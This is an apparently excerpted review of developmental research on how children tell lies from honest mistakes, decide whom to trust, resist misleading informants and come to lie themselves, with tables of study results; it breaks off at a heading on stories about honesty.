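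Kelly, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *The Understanding of Communicative Intentions in Children with Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*, repeated the task with jam in place of Vegemite. They asked 93 hearing children aged three to eleven whether each bear had lied or made a mistake. The children did better with age and made hardly any errors from about seven. The researchers also scored each child out of four, with one point each for identifying the liar, identifying the mistaken bear, saying which bear was naughty and explaining why. A subgroup of 26 children with an average age of about five and a half had a mean score of 2.77, so many young children still had trouble even with wording meant to help them.

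Lyon and colleagues' second study is a more serious problem for Siegal and Peterson. They tested 128 children aged three to five on "mistake", "right" and "wrong" as well as "truth" and "lie". The children knew which words went with true statements and which with false ones, but they showed little awareness that a liar knows the truth and a mistaken person doesn't. According to Vendetti and colleagues, the children did worse than chance when they had to keep track of a character's knowledge to tell a lie from a mistake. Guessing would have produced better scores, so they were probably following some rule that gave wrong answers.

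The dispute is therefore about both the wording of the question and the concept of a lie. Changing the question clearly helps some preschoolers, and those who judge liars more harshly than mistaken speakers must have some idea of the difference. But if wording were the only difficulty, children who knew the word "mistake" should have done well in Lyon and colleagues' study. It seems more likely that preschoolers can notice a speaker's ignorance some time before they connect it with the meaning of "lie", and that they don't reliably do so until they are at school.

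### What a child needs to understand

A lie depends on what the speaker believes, so children who understand false beliefs should be better at recognising lies. Vendetti and colleagues tested this with 54 four-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds. Each child heard eight stories. In four, a character had done something wrong and either lied about it or confessed, and in the other four, a character disliked something and either said so or told a polite lie. The children said whether each statement was a lie or the truth, how good or bad it was, and whether the speaker should be punished.

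Four-year-olds identified lies and truths better than chance, but they judged and punished liars no differently from truth-tellers. Five-year-olds identified both more accurately, were harder on liars than on truth-tellers, and were harder on lies about misdeeds than on polite lies. Children with better false-belief understanding were better at identifying both lies and truths. Children's moral judgements of lies were related to second-order false-belief understanding, the more advanced ability to grasp what one person believes about another person's beliefs, which usually develops at around five or six.

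None of these stories contained an honest mistake. In the stories about misdeeds, a child could get every answer right by comparing what the character said with what had happened, without considering the character's beliefs. The stories about polite lies were a better test because the speakers lied about what they thought. The link with false-belief understanding may also partly reflect another ability that helps with both tasks, such as following a story.

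A 2010 study by Maas, which Yeter and colleagues describe, also used a falsehood about the speaker's own mind. In the story, a girl turned down an invitation to play because she had to help her mother, and promised to play another time. In one version she meant it, and in the other she just didn't want to play with her friend. The experimenter told the children what the girl was thinking. Four-year-olds who passed a false-belief test called the sincere girl's statement a promise and the insincere girl's a lie. This suggests that some four-year-olds can use a speaker's thoughts to identify a lie if an adult tells them what the speaker is thinking, which rarely happens outside a story.

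But understanding what someone knows is not enough to tell a lie from a mistake. Kelly and colleagues also gave the bread task to 26 deaf or hard-of-hearing children with hearing parents. The children were aged six to eleven, but their average vocabulary was that of a child of almost six. They knew which bear had seen the mould, yet they scored 2.15 out of 4 for saying which had lied and why. Hearing children of the same age all scored 4.

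Kelly and colleagues think these children had missed out on conversation. In conversation, children find out that people see things differently, come across lies and mistakes, and sometimes hear people talk about them. They can learn from all of this without being corrected. Ten other deaf children, who had grown up with parents fluent in British Sign Language, did as well as hearing children of their age, which fits the idea that access to conversation matters more than hearing.

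The evidence for this is indirect, because Kelly and colleagues measured the children's vocabulary and not how much conversation they had had. Some of the children might have recognised the lie but not known the words. To try to allow for this, Kelly and colleagues also asked which bear was naughty, a word that British parents use more often, but the deaf children had trouble with that question too. The hearing children who scored 2.77 had the same vocabulary level as the deaf children, and the difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant. But with only 26 children in each group, Kelly and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate delay beyond the one in vocabulary.

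### Do children excuse an honest mistake?

A child may be able to use the distinction between a lie and a mistake without knowing the word "lie". If she understands that someone was wrong only because he couldn't see, she can trust him once he can. In several experiments, Erika Nurmsoo and Elizabeth Robinson tested whether children do this and got conflicting results.

The blindfold experiments mentioned earlier come from Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), *Identifying unreliable informants*. The first used the standard naming films with 123 three- to five-year-olds, but for half of the children, the speaker who was always wrong was blindfolded with a scarf. The experimenter then pointed out that the scarf had come off, and the two speakers gave different names for a new object. Children still tended to prefer the speaker who had been right.

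That may have been sensible, since the blindfolded speaker had never shown that he or she knew any names. A second experiment, with 148 children aged three to seven, removed this problem by making both speakers wrong every time, one while blindfolded and the other with a clear view. The children showed no preference, although someone who calls a ball a mug while looking at it is surely the worse informant. Even the six- and seven-year-olds didn't take the blindfold into account when choosing whom to believe, though 82% of them explained that the blindfolded speaker had been wrong because he or she couldn't see.

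A third experiment, with 28 children aged about five, began with both speakers correctly saying that a book was for reading, before either put on a blindfold. This didn't help either.

*Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) describes a game with a puppet in which the children were much more forgiving. The experimenter hid one of two toys in a tunnel, and the child and the puppet took turns to say which one it was. The toys differed either in colour, so a player had to look to tell them apart, or in hardness, so a player had to feel. The puppet was wrong three times in a row. For 35 of the children, it had lacked the information it needed each time, for example because it had only felt a toy when the two differed in colour. For the other 32, it had been fully informed. Then, on two trials, the child guessed with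 too little information and the puppet, now properly informed, contradicted her. Of the 35 children whose puppet had an excuse for its earlier mistakes, 25 believed it both times, compared with 11 of the 32 whose puppet had none.

Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009), in *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, went on to test errors that came from a false belief. They showed 97 children aged three to five that a cereal box, a building-blocks box and a DVD case each contained a toy cat. A puppet called Dexter then said what was in them. In one condition he saw only the outsides and named the usual contents. In the other he looked inside and still named the wrong contents, such as a cow in the DVD case. Finally, the child guessed what was in a crayon box, and Dexter looked inside and contradicted the guess.

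For each of the four main comparisons, the table shows the share of choices in which children believed an informant who had been wrong before.

| Experiment | Errors with a good excuse | Errors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Naming films, other speaker always right | 40% | 29% |
| Naming films, both speakers wrong | 51% | 49% |
| Tunnel game | 80% | 50% |
| Boxes | 57% | 20% |

In the naming films with an accurate speaker, the difference wasn't significant at either age, and it falls just short of significance when the two age groups are combined (p ≈ .08). Children may have been slightly inclined to excuse the blindfolded speaker when the other speaker was right, but they showed no sign of this when both were wrong.

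The box experiment has a complication. Most of the children expected another cat in the crayon box. Dexter told these children that it held crayons if he had an excuse and a fish if he didn't. Crayons are more likely in a crayon box, so the children who were told crayons had another reason to believe him. The comparison is fairer among children who expected crayons, because Dexter told all of them that the box held a fish. Among them, 17 of the 24 whose Dexter had an excuse believed him, compared with 3 of the 11 whose Dexter didn't. The numbers are small, but the difference is large and in the same direction.

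When Dexter's errors were excusable, children who could explain them (he "saw the picture") believed him 75% of the time, and the rest believed him 41% of the time. Passing a standard false-belief test beforehand made no such difference. Belief seems to depend on whether a child thinks of the explanation in the situation, and a child who can pass the test may still not think of it.

Yet the six- and seven-year-olds who watched the blindfolded speaker could explain the errors too. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest two reasons why this didn't affect their choices. Nobody in the films reacted when a person called a ball a mug, which may have seemed so odd that the children stopped thinking about the speakers' minds. Or children may be stricter about words, which they will use for years, than about which toy is in a tunnel today. The puppet game also began with the experimenter explaining that you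 can't feel a colour, so those children had just heard why someone might be wrong.

Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo (2011), in *Gaining knowledge via other minds*, also found that three- and four-year-olds considered whether an informant had seen what was in a box when her suggestion was already available. When children had to ask for a suggestion, even four- and five-year-olds were no more likely to ask an informant, or to trust her answer, if she had seen inside. A child who can judge the answers she is given may therefore still be poor at finding the right person to ask.

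All of these experiments compare errors that had a good excuse with errors that had no explanation. They don't show that children suspected the fully informed puppet of lying, because the puppet gave no sign of wanting to mislead anyone, and a child might just as well have thought it was silly.

### Intent and outcome

A well-meant false statement can do as much damage as a lie. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* describes two experiments, one varying the harm and the other the speaker's intention. In the first, a speaker wrongly identified an object, and as a result either a puppet lost something that belonged to her or someone threw away a paper ball. Children judged the speaker more harshly when the puppet lost her property. In the second, the puppet always lost her property, but only some speakers had intended this, and children took the intention into account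 as well.

So preschoolers can consider both what a speaker wanted and what happened. But they were judging how bad the speaker was, and a child can think badly of someone and still believe the next thing that person says. The experiment with the lying puppet showed that three-year-olds may keep following an informant even after a warning.

### Which clues children use

Outside a story, a child has to work out what a speaker was thinking from clues. Researchers have tested some of these clues in children much more thoroughly than others.

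| Clue | Suggests a lie | Suggests a mistake | Tested in children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | The speaker had seen what happened | The speaker hadn't seen it, or had seen only part of it | Yes, for both naming lies and deciding whom to believe |
| Motive | The speaker gains if the hearer believes it | The speaker gains nothing | Yes, for naming lies |
| Pattern of errors | Always wrong, or wrong only when it is useful | Sometimes right, and wrong mostly on hard questions | Yes for the number and size of errors, but not as a way of naming lies |
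| Reaction when corrected | Insists, or changes the story | Accepts the correction | Not on its own in any of these experiments |

The most useful clue is whether the speaker had access to the truth, because a person who doesn't know the truth can't knowingly contradict it. She can still be dishonest by pretending to know. A speaker who did have access may have joked or made a slip, so access alone doesn't prove that she lied.

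Speakers sometimes reveal by accident what they know. Yeter and colleagues told 128 Dutch children aged four to fourteen about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put "something" there. One boy says he didn't put anything in the bed, and the other says he didn't put an apple in it. The experimenter asked the children who had done it, avoiding the word "lying" because younger children might not fully understand it. Of the children, 73% picked the boy who mentioned the apple and explained that he shouldn't have known what it was. Twelve-year-olds almost always did so. Children who passed a false-belief test did better, even allowing for age. The boy's slip shows that he knew about the apple, but it only makes it likely that he lied, because he might have seen his brother put it there.

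The evidence on motive is mixed. In a 2015 study that Vendetti and colleagues describe, children aged seven, nine and eleven were less likely to call a false statement a lie if the speaker meant to be kind. In *If Someone is Wrong but Sincere, Is It a Lie?*, children judged a lie less harshly when the motive was kind, but they were no less likely to call it a lie. The researchers suggest that children in earlier studies took a selfish motive as a sign of dishonesty, and that children in this study didn't need to because they were told whether the speaker was honest.

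The earlier calculation showed why an unbroken run of wrong answers can point to a deceiver rather than a guesser. Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) summarise evidence that four-year-olds compare how often people have been right. This evidence shows whom children prefer to learn from, but not whether they take such a run of errors as a sign of lying.

How people react to correction would be worth testing, since someone who has made an honest mistake usually has no reason to defend it. The experiment with Dexter comes closest to such a test. After his three errors, the experimenter remarked that Dexter wasn't doing very well, and Dexter told the child he wanted to get the next one right and asked for help. He did this in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether it made children trust him more. But it clearly wasn't enough to restore their trust in the condition where he had looked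 inside the boxes, since only one child in five believed him there.

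## Dealing with a single informant who misleads

A child who disbelieved Dexter could rely on her own guess about what was in the crayon box. Disbelieving someone is harder when the child has no other information. Psychologists study this with a hiding game, in which an adult hides a sticker under one of two cups and then indicates the empty one.

### Why one informant is harder than two

Mascaro and Morin (2014) point out in *Gullible's travel* that three-year-olds seem most gullible when they have to treat a single informant's claim as false and infer that the opposite is true. The same children often choose sensibly between two people who disagree.

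Suppose a child thinks that one woman is right 90% of the time and another 80%. The child trusts both, but if they disagree she will believe the first, so even a small difference in trust can decide her choice. When a single informant tells her which of two cups hides a sticker, she should look under the other cup only if she expects the informant to be wrong more than half the time. Her trust could fall from 90% to 60% without changing where she looks. She also has to work out for herself that the sticker must be under the other cup, whereas a second informant would have told her.

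### Ten rounds of pointing, eight rounds of lies

In *Children's comprehension of deceptive points*, Couillard and Woodward (1999) played the game with 30 children aged three to four and a half. They told the children that the woman giving the clues was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they lost. In each of ten rounds, she either pointed to the empty bowl or put a marker on it, and the children then found out where the sticker had been. The youngest children kept searching where she pointed but were less likely to keep following the marker.

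Vikram Jaswal and colleagues (2010) compared speech with an arrow in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*. Some three-year-olds heard an adult say that a sticker was under a cup that was actually empty. Others had learned in an earlier game that an arrow marked the cup with a toy inside, and they saw the adult silently put the arrow on the empty cup. Every child chose the wrong cup in the first of eight rounds.

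The children who saw the arrow soon started choosing the other cup. According to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*, they found the sticker about five times out of eight. Those who heard the adult speak found it only 1.4 times on average, though they would have found it about four times by guessing. The University of Virginia (2010) reported that nine of the 16 children in this group never found it, so the other seven averaged about three. Reminding the group that the adult had been tricky didn't help about half of them.

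These children had plenty of feedback. They saw an empty cup after every wrong choice, and they could keep any sticker they found on the first try. (The experimenters occasionally gave a sticker to children who kept failing, which may have made the failures matter a little less.)

A strong expectation that people are helpful can't explain this by itself. The adult hid the sticker herself, so the child only has to judge whether the adult is helping. With the three-year-olds' prior from Shafto and colleagues' model (0.9, with a strength of 3), the child's estimate of the chance that the adult will help falls to 45% after three false statements. A child who chose each cup in proportion to how likely she thought it was to hold the sticker would then find about four stickers in eight rounds. To find only 1.4, she would need a prior with a strength of about 37. But a child who believed so firmly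 that people are helpful should also have kept following the arrow, because an adult had put it there.

### Do children trust speech, or anyone who communicates?

Jaswal concluded that young children have a specific bias to believe what people tell them. This bias saves them from evaluating every statement, and it usually works because parents mostly tell children what they believe is true. In a second experiment, three-year-olds were more likely to be wrong when they could see and hear the deceptive speaker than when they could only hear her.

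Pointing seems to have a similar effect. Mascaro and Morin describe a study in which three-year-olds watched one person hide a ball under one of four cups while another looked away. When the two people then grasped different cups, the children could easily say which person knew where the ball was. When the two people pointed to different cups instead, the children chose at random, even though they remembered who had hidden the ball.

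However, a child who learns to avoid the box marked by an arrow may not have learned to distrust the person who put it there. She may instead have decided that the arrow means "it isn't here". In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) tested this by changing the informant partway through. An experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that a puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a pompom. The puppet then marked the empty box in every round, with a square of paper in one experiment and an arrow in the other. After ten rounds with the paper, or four with the arrow, a nice puppet who wanted the children to win took over and used the same signal. The table shows how often the children chose the box with the signal.

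| Rounds | Paper marker (25 children) | Arrow (28 children) | Arrow, only the 11 who had learned to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two with the mean puppet | 62% | 75% | 95% |
| Last two with the mean puppet | 16% | 50% | 23% |
| Two with the nice puppet | 20% | 66% | 18% |

The children who had learned to avoid the mean puppet's signal mostly kept avoiding it when the nice puppet used it. If they had avoided it because they distrusted the mean puppet, they should have followed it again. Children who met only the nice puppet followed the paper signal 62.5% of the time and the arrow 94% of the time. Mascaro and Sperber think the children who avoided the signal had trusted both puppets and changed their minds about what it meant.

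The evidence is weaker for the arrow, because the group as a whole partly returned to following it and the argument depends on 11 children. Mascaro and Sperber also admit that the children may have formed a habit of choosing the other box and been slow to change it. On either explanation, the children in Jaswal's experiment who learned not to follow the arrow need not have been more suspicious than those who kept believing the spoken lies. A three-year-old can reinterpret an arrow much more easily than she can decide that "it's under the yellow cup" means the red one.

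Other evidence suggests that children trust more than speech. Gail Heyman and colleagues (2013) found that three-year-olds had trouble distrusting someone who used an unfamiliar signal if that person was obviously trying to communicate with them.

### Weak self-control or high expectations

Some children may suspect that a statement is false but be unable to stop themselves from acting on it. *Can't stop believing* (Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues, 2014) found some support for this with 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half. Each child and an adult watched a simple event several times. The child said what had happened, the adult contradicted this, and an experimenter asked the child to settle the disagreement. The children who repeatedly gave in to the adult did worse on a separate test of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response.

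Mascaro and Morin accept that self-control may explain some of the differences between children but doubt that it explains why three-year-olds are so trusting. In five studies, Heyman and colleagues found no robust link between self-control and resistance to deception. If young children couldn't resist a confident speaker, they should also believe whoever spoke last when two people disagree, but they don't.

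An experiment by Mascaro provides stronger evidence against weak self-control as the reason three-year-olds fail games with a misleading informant. Three-year-olds played a hiding game with such an informant, but the experimenter told them that what the informant said was "not true". They rejected the claim and worked out where the object was. As in the games three-year-olds fail, they had to choose the box the informant hadn't indicated, so they must have had enough self-control to do it.

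When the experimenter later asked what the informant had said, many of these children wrongly remembered him pointing to the right box. They made no such error about which box he had touched. They seem to have expected statements to be true so strongly that they remembered his false statement as a true one.

Mascaro and Morin's "Optimist Epistemologist" hypothesis is that young children understand that statements can be false but seldom consider the possibility, because they trust people who tell them things. With Sperber, they tested this on 125 children in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties* (2016). Three-year-olds could hide information and lie in simple settings, but they tended to be honest when the same settings also gave them a chance to inform someone. Four-year-olds could treat statements as false but still trusted deceptive informants.

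This fits well with how three-year-olds play hide-and-seek. They often announce where they are going to hide or, when it is their turn to seek, tell the other player where to hide.

Optimism explains why children don't expect an adult's first lie, but it is less clear why they still don't expect the eighth. Perhaps an empty cup shows a child only that the last statement was wrong. To predict that the next one will be wrong too, she needs some idea of why the adult keeps getting it wrong, and a child who doesn't think of deception may treat each failure as a separate accident. This would also explain why telling her "that's not true" helps when finding seven empty cups doesn't. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't rule out a smaller role for self-control.

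### Warnings about liars

How much a warning helps depends on how much the child has to work out from it. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred the word of a kind informant to that of a mean one. In the second, which included the "big liar" puppet described earlier, only children aged four and over recognised that the puppet's false statements were false. In the third, the experimenter told the children that the informant meant to deceive them but didn't call it a liar. Children began to recognise its lies at about four and improved over the next two years.

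| What the experimenter tells the child | What she still has to work out | When she can use it |
|---|---|---|
| What he says is not true | The object is in the other place | 3 |
| He is a liar | What he says now is false, so the object is in the other place | 4 |
| He wants to deceive you | He will probably say something false, and then the rest | From about 4, improving up to 6 |

Three-year-olds know what "mean" implies in other situations. In every round of the 2019 experiments, the researchers asked the children whether the puppet was mean and whether it wanted them to find the pompom, and they excluded children who kept answering wrong. So most of the children knew the puppet was against them, but they still didn't expect it to mislead them.

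### Tricksters and rivals

Outside the laboratory, people seldom say that they mean to mislead, so children have to judge them by what they do. Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman (2011) showed 90 children aged three to five helpers, who were happy to give others correct advice about a hidden sticker, and tricksters, who were happy to give wrong advice. Three-year-olds accepted advice from both. Four-year-olds were more sceptical, but equally so of helpers and tricksters, even though other questions showed that they could tell the two apart. Only five-year-olds consistently preferred the helpers' advice.

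A child might also notice that someone would gain by misleading her. Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018), in *Why should I trust you?*, tested this with 95 children aged five and seven. Each child could win a sticker by finding a ball in one of two boxes. A puppet had seen where the ball was. The puppet was either a partner, which won a sticker if the child succeeded, or a rival, which won one if the child failed. The experimenter left the room and the puppet whispered, "Psst, the ball is in the blue box." The hint was always false. After the child had chosen a box and seen the result, the puppet gave another hint, for the other box.

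| Age and puppet | Distrusted the first hint | Distrusted the second hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5, partner | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| 5, rival | 6 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| 7, partner | 1 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| 7, rival | 11 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Children of both ages distrusted the rival's first hint more than the partner's, but more than half of the seven-year-olds still believed the rival. After one false hint, most children stopped believing either puppet, unlike the three-year-olds who kept searching under the wrong cup through eight rounds.

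Stengelin and colleagues conclude that the puppet's motives no longer mattered once it had misled the children. That seems right for the seven-year-olds, but 11 of the 24 five-year-olds trusted the partner again, compared with only 3 of 23 who trusted the rival again, so some of the younger children may have thought the partner had made an honest mistake. The children may also have been less suspicious than the second round suggests. A child who distrusted the puppet would have chosen the box that was empty in the first round, but so would a child who just expected the ball to move.

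Children become suspicious sooner if a game makes deception an obvious possibility. In a study by Itai Sher and colleagues (2014), an adult stood to gain if the child made a mistake, and a second experimenter openly asked that adult for a hint. About half of the five-year-olds and nearly all of the seven-year-olds distrusted the adult from the start. Most lies are unprompted, though, as the hint was in Stengelin and colleagues' experiment.

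Practice at deceiving others may help children notice when someone could be deceiving them. *Training young children in strategic deception promotes epistemic vigilance* (2022) reports that such training makes children better at resisting misleading informants. But children don't need this practice to distrust someone. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children from the Hai||om, a people of northern Namibia, distrusted rivals of their own age without trying to deceive them.

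Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) had children aged four to nine search for rewards using testimony that varied in reliability. Children past preschool age were still biased towards believing the testimony, particularly when it was uncertain.

### People who are hard to fool

When someone passes on a claim she heard from someone else, the claim's value depends partly on whether she would have noticed a lie. In the Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant*, Diana Mazzarella and colleagues (2026) tested whether children aged four to seven consider this. The children saw one informant who had refused to believe a dishonest source and another who had believed it. From the age of four to five, they were more likely to trust the careful one.

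The same children also had to deal with dishonest informants themselves, and they got better at this between the ages of four and seven. They trusted an informant less when the experimenter described it as lying or meaning harm than when she just called it mean. This agrees with the earlier evidence that preschoolers don't readily associate "mean" with lying.

Surprisingly, children can judge another person's gullibility while they are still quite gullible themselves. This may be partly because they had two informants to compare, so a slight preference for the careful one would have been enough.

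### Robots and voice assistants

If children have a bias to believe speech, they should also tend to believe a talking machine. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, taught new words to 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. Each child had a single informant, either accurate or inaccurate, which was a voice assistant, a robot or a human. The children trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they generally trusted even the humans who had been wrong.

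Humans, robots and voice assistants can all talk, so speech alone can't explain why the children were more forgiving of people. This fits Jaswal's finding that a speaker misled children more when they could see her. Geng and colleagues also asked the children how far they thought their informant had a mind and will of its own. The answers helped explain differences in their trust in voice assistants and humans, but not in robots.

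Preschoolers may have stronger expectations of people because they have learned so much from them, in which case a few errors would damage a machine's reputation more than a person's. Or they may think that a person who calls a ball a shoe is playing, but a machine that does so is broken and will keep getting things wrong. Whatever the reason, these children used the machines' track records the way researchers usually hope children will use people's, so they were able to lower their trust in a single informant that made mistakes.

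### Testimony against one's own eyes

Children reject a false claim more easily when they have seen the truth. Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) found that most four-year-olds ignored even a previously reliable informant whose testimony conflicted with what they had seen.

In Lili Ma and Patricia Ganea's *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy in one place, then heard the adult say it was in another. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen it go, but most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was.

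It can be reasonable for a child to believe an adult who contradicts what she saw. Suppose she believes adults are right nine times out of ten about which of two places holds a toy. If she was 95% sure of what she saw, then by Bayes' rule her memory still has a 68% chance of being right after the adult contradicts her. If she was only 80% sure, that chance falls to 31%, and she should believe the adult. A three-year-old who gives in to adults may therefore be less certain of her memory, more confident in adults, or less able to hold back from acting on what they say, and we can't tell which from her choice of hiding place.

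Three-year-olds also need little evidence to change their minds in this situation. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* cites research in which seeing an adult be unreliable just once was enough to reverse children's initial belief in her false testimony. Eight false statements were not enough for many children in the sticker game, but that task was harder. Those children had only the adult's word to go on and had to infer the opposite of what she said, whereas a child who saw where the toy went only has to trust the adult less than her own memory.

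### Checking before deciding

A child who is unsure of a claim can sometimes check it before deciding whether to believe it. Evan Orticio, Stephanie Meyer and Celeste Kidd (2024) studied when children do this. According to Scientific American, they recruited 122 children aged four to seven in parks near the University of California, Berkeley, for a fact-checking game.

The children first saw statements about familiar animals on a tablet. Some saw only true statements, while others also saw obviously false ones, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. They then met 20 cartoon aliens called Zorpies, all wearing dark glasses, and were told that all Zorpies have three eyes. Before deciding whether this was true, they could tap as many aliens as they liked to remove the aliens' glasses.

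The larger the share of false statements children had seen, the more aliens they checked. Nobody had told them to be careful, and what they knew about zebras didn't help them judge a claim about aliens. They had used errors they could spot themselves to learn something about how far to trust the tablet in general.

Checking more aliens is worthwhile because a single exception would disprove the claim. If two of the 20 aliens had only two eyes, a child who looked at three of them would have a 28% chance of finding an exception, and one who looked at ten would have a 76% chance. This effort makes sense when a source has often been wrong. The experiment supports letting children meet some errors they can recognise, but other errors would give them no reason to check. The tablet had no motive to mislead them, so these results don't show that the children would have been equally careful with a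 friendly adult.

St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025), in *The quest for truth*, followed 144 children aged five to seven from when they heard a surprising claim until after they had a chance to test it. One person made the claim, in either a local or a foreign accent. Almost all the children said at first that they believed it, but the speaker's accent affected how they tested the claim and whether they still endorsed it later.

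If St. Pierre and colleagues had stopped after the first question, they would have concluded that these children believed nearly anything, no matter who said it. But a child may give the same yes because she is convinced, because she doesn't want to contradict an adult, or because she is willing to accept the claim until she can check it, and only the third reason gives her much cause to check.

Rejecting a claim can be just as misleading, as the children who avoided the arrow showed. A researcher can learn more by also changing the informant, giving the child a chance to check when nobody is watching, and asking again afterwards. The way a child complies can also reveal doubts that a record of the child's choice would miss. In Mou and colleagues' experiments with strangers at school, the five- and six-year-olds who agreed to leave hesitated longer than the younger children, especially if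 the stranger had got their parents' names wrong.

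## Teaching children to be honest

Between the ages of five and seven, children grow warier of people who would gain by misleading them. Many of the same children will mislead an adult to stay out of trouble, so learning to judge other people's honesty is separate from learning to be honest. A child's opinion of a liar in a story also poorly predicts what the child will do when she has something to hide, so psychologists have had to create situations that test this directly.

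### The temptation experiment

Researchers usually test children's honesty with the temptation resistance paradigm. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014), the child sits with her back to a table and guesses toys from their sounds. The first two, a duck that quacks and a cat that meows, are easy. The third plays music from a greeting card, so the child can't guess what it is. The experimenter puts this toy on the table, tells the child not to turn around, and leaves for a minute to fetch a storybook from her car. A hidden camera records whether the child peeks. When the experimenter comes back, she covers the toy and asks the child whether she peeked.

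Most children peek, including 198 of the 268 Canadian children in Lee and colleagues' first experiment. The share who peeked ranged from 88% of the three-year-olds to 68% of the seven-year-olds. Only the 198 children who peeked had a reason to lie about it.

Children start lying about peeking early. According to The Psychologist, Angela Evans and Kang Lee tested 65 two- and three-year-olds in this way, and 80% peeked. About a quarter of the two-year-olds lied about it, compared with 90% of the children older than 43 months. But when the experimenter asked what the toy was, 76% of the liars told her, which psychologists call semantic leakage. Trum gives the example of a child who denies looking, then says that the toy is a red doggie and that she knows because she saw it.

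### What a child needs in order to lie

Yeter and colleagues summarise Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee's 2008 proposal that lying develops in three stages. From about two, some children deny what they did without meaning to deceive anyone. Their "no" may mean "I wish I hadn't". Between three and four, they deny it and try to look innocent, but usually give themselves away when questioned further. Between six and eight, they learn to keep their story consistent.

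Talwar and Lee tested children aged three to eight and found that those with better false-belief understanding and inhibitory control were more likely to deny having looked at the toy. Children with better second-order false-belief understanding were better at keeping the lie consistent afterward. That makes sense, because a child who wants to seem innocent has to think about what the adult will expect her to know. An adult who believes she never looked won't expect her to know that the toy is a dog, so she has to pretend not to know.

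Later work suggests that these links are weak. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. False-belief understanding didn't predict how the children's lying developed, but simpler insights did, such as that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know it. For a first denial, perhaps a child only has to realise that the experimenter was out of the room.

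*Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (2022) questions whether children who can't yet reason about false beliefs can lie deliberately. It also points out that the experiment demands a lot of self-control, because the child first has to resist peeking at the toy. Children who don't peek never have to decide whether to lie. The researchers therefore measure lying in a group that lacks many of the most self-controlled children, which could hide part of the connection between self-control and lying.

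### Honest because they can't lie

A training experiment can show whether understanding other minds makes children lie, which correlations alone can't. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues studied three-year-olds who had been unable to deceive. They taught some of the children about mental states, including false beliefs, and the others about physical concepts. The children then played a game in which they could keep a sticker by misleading an experimenter about where it was. Those taught about mental states began to deceive consistently and still did more than a month later. The others lied significantly less.

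The training included nothing about stickers or winning. In a release from the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers argue that the children can't just have memorised what they were taught, because they used it to solve a new problem.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that Ding's team repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training, and that both groups lied more as the days went by. The trained children still lied more than the other group.

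In 2018, Ding, Gail Heyman and colleagues studied the game's effect without any training. Children just under three played against an adult for treats, ten rounds a day for ten days. In each round the child hid a treat, the adult asked where it was, and if the child told the truth, the adult took it. At first the children showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most had worked out how to do it and did so systematically. Those with better theory of mind and self-control worked it out sooner. Nobody told the children that they had answered wrongly or suggested a better answer. They were trained only in the sense that they had up to a hundred chances to lose a treat, though Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) cite this work as evidence that children under four need extensive training before they can deceive to win a game.

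Misleading an opponent in a hiding game is closer to bluffing at cards than to denying a misdeed, and the children may have seen it that way, so it would be unfair to conclude that the researchers corrupted them. The title of the 2015 paper calls the children honest, but before the training they told the truth because they didn't know how to lie. Once they knew how, they could win a sticker by lying and had no strong reason not to.

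Gao and colleagues found that older children can use the same kind of understanding for kinder purposes. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and asked about it, and kept only those who didn't pretend to like it. Of the 66 children in the final sample, 32 had four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, and the other 34 discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group was more likely to tell a polite lie about a disappointing present. (Each group had its lessons together with its own student teacher, so the teacher may have made some of the difference.)

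So as children understand minds better, they get better at both selfish and polite lies. How they use this skill depends on what they want, and their motive to be honest has to come from something other than understanding minds.

Knowing that lying is wrong doesn't seem to make children honest. Courts in some countries have asked child witnesses to show that they understand what a lie is, assuming that children who do are less likely to lie. Talwar, Lee and colleagues (2002) tested this assumption in *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors*, using the peeking game in three experiments. Most of the children understood lying and knew they should tell the truth, but many still lied about peeking. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* (2025) reported that four- and five-year-olds' actual lying was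 unrelated to how well they understood lies or how harshly they judged them. When lying would benefit only themselves, children could predict that they would tell the truth and then lie for the reward.

### Stories about honesty

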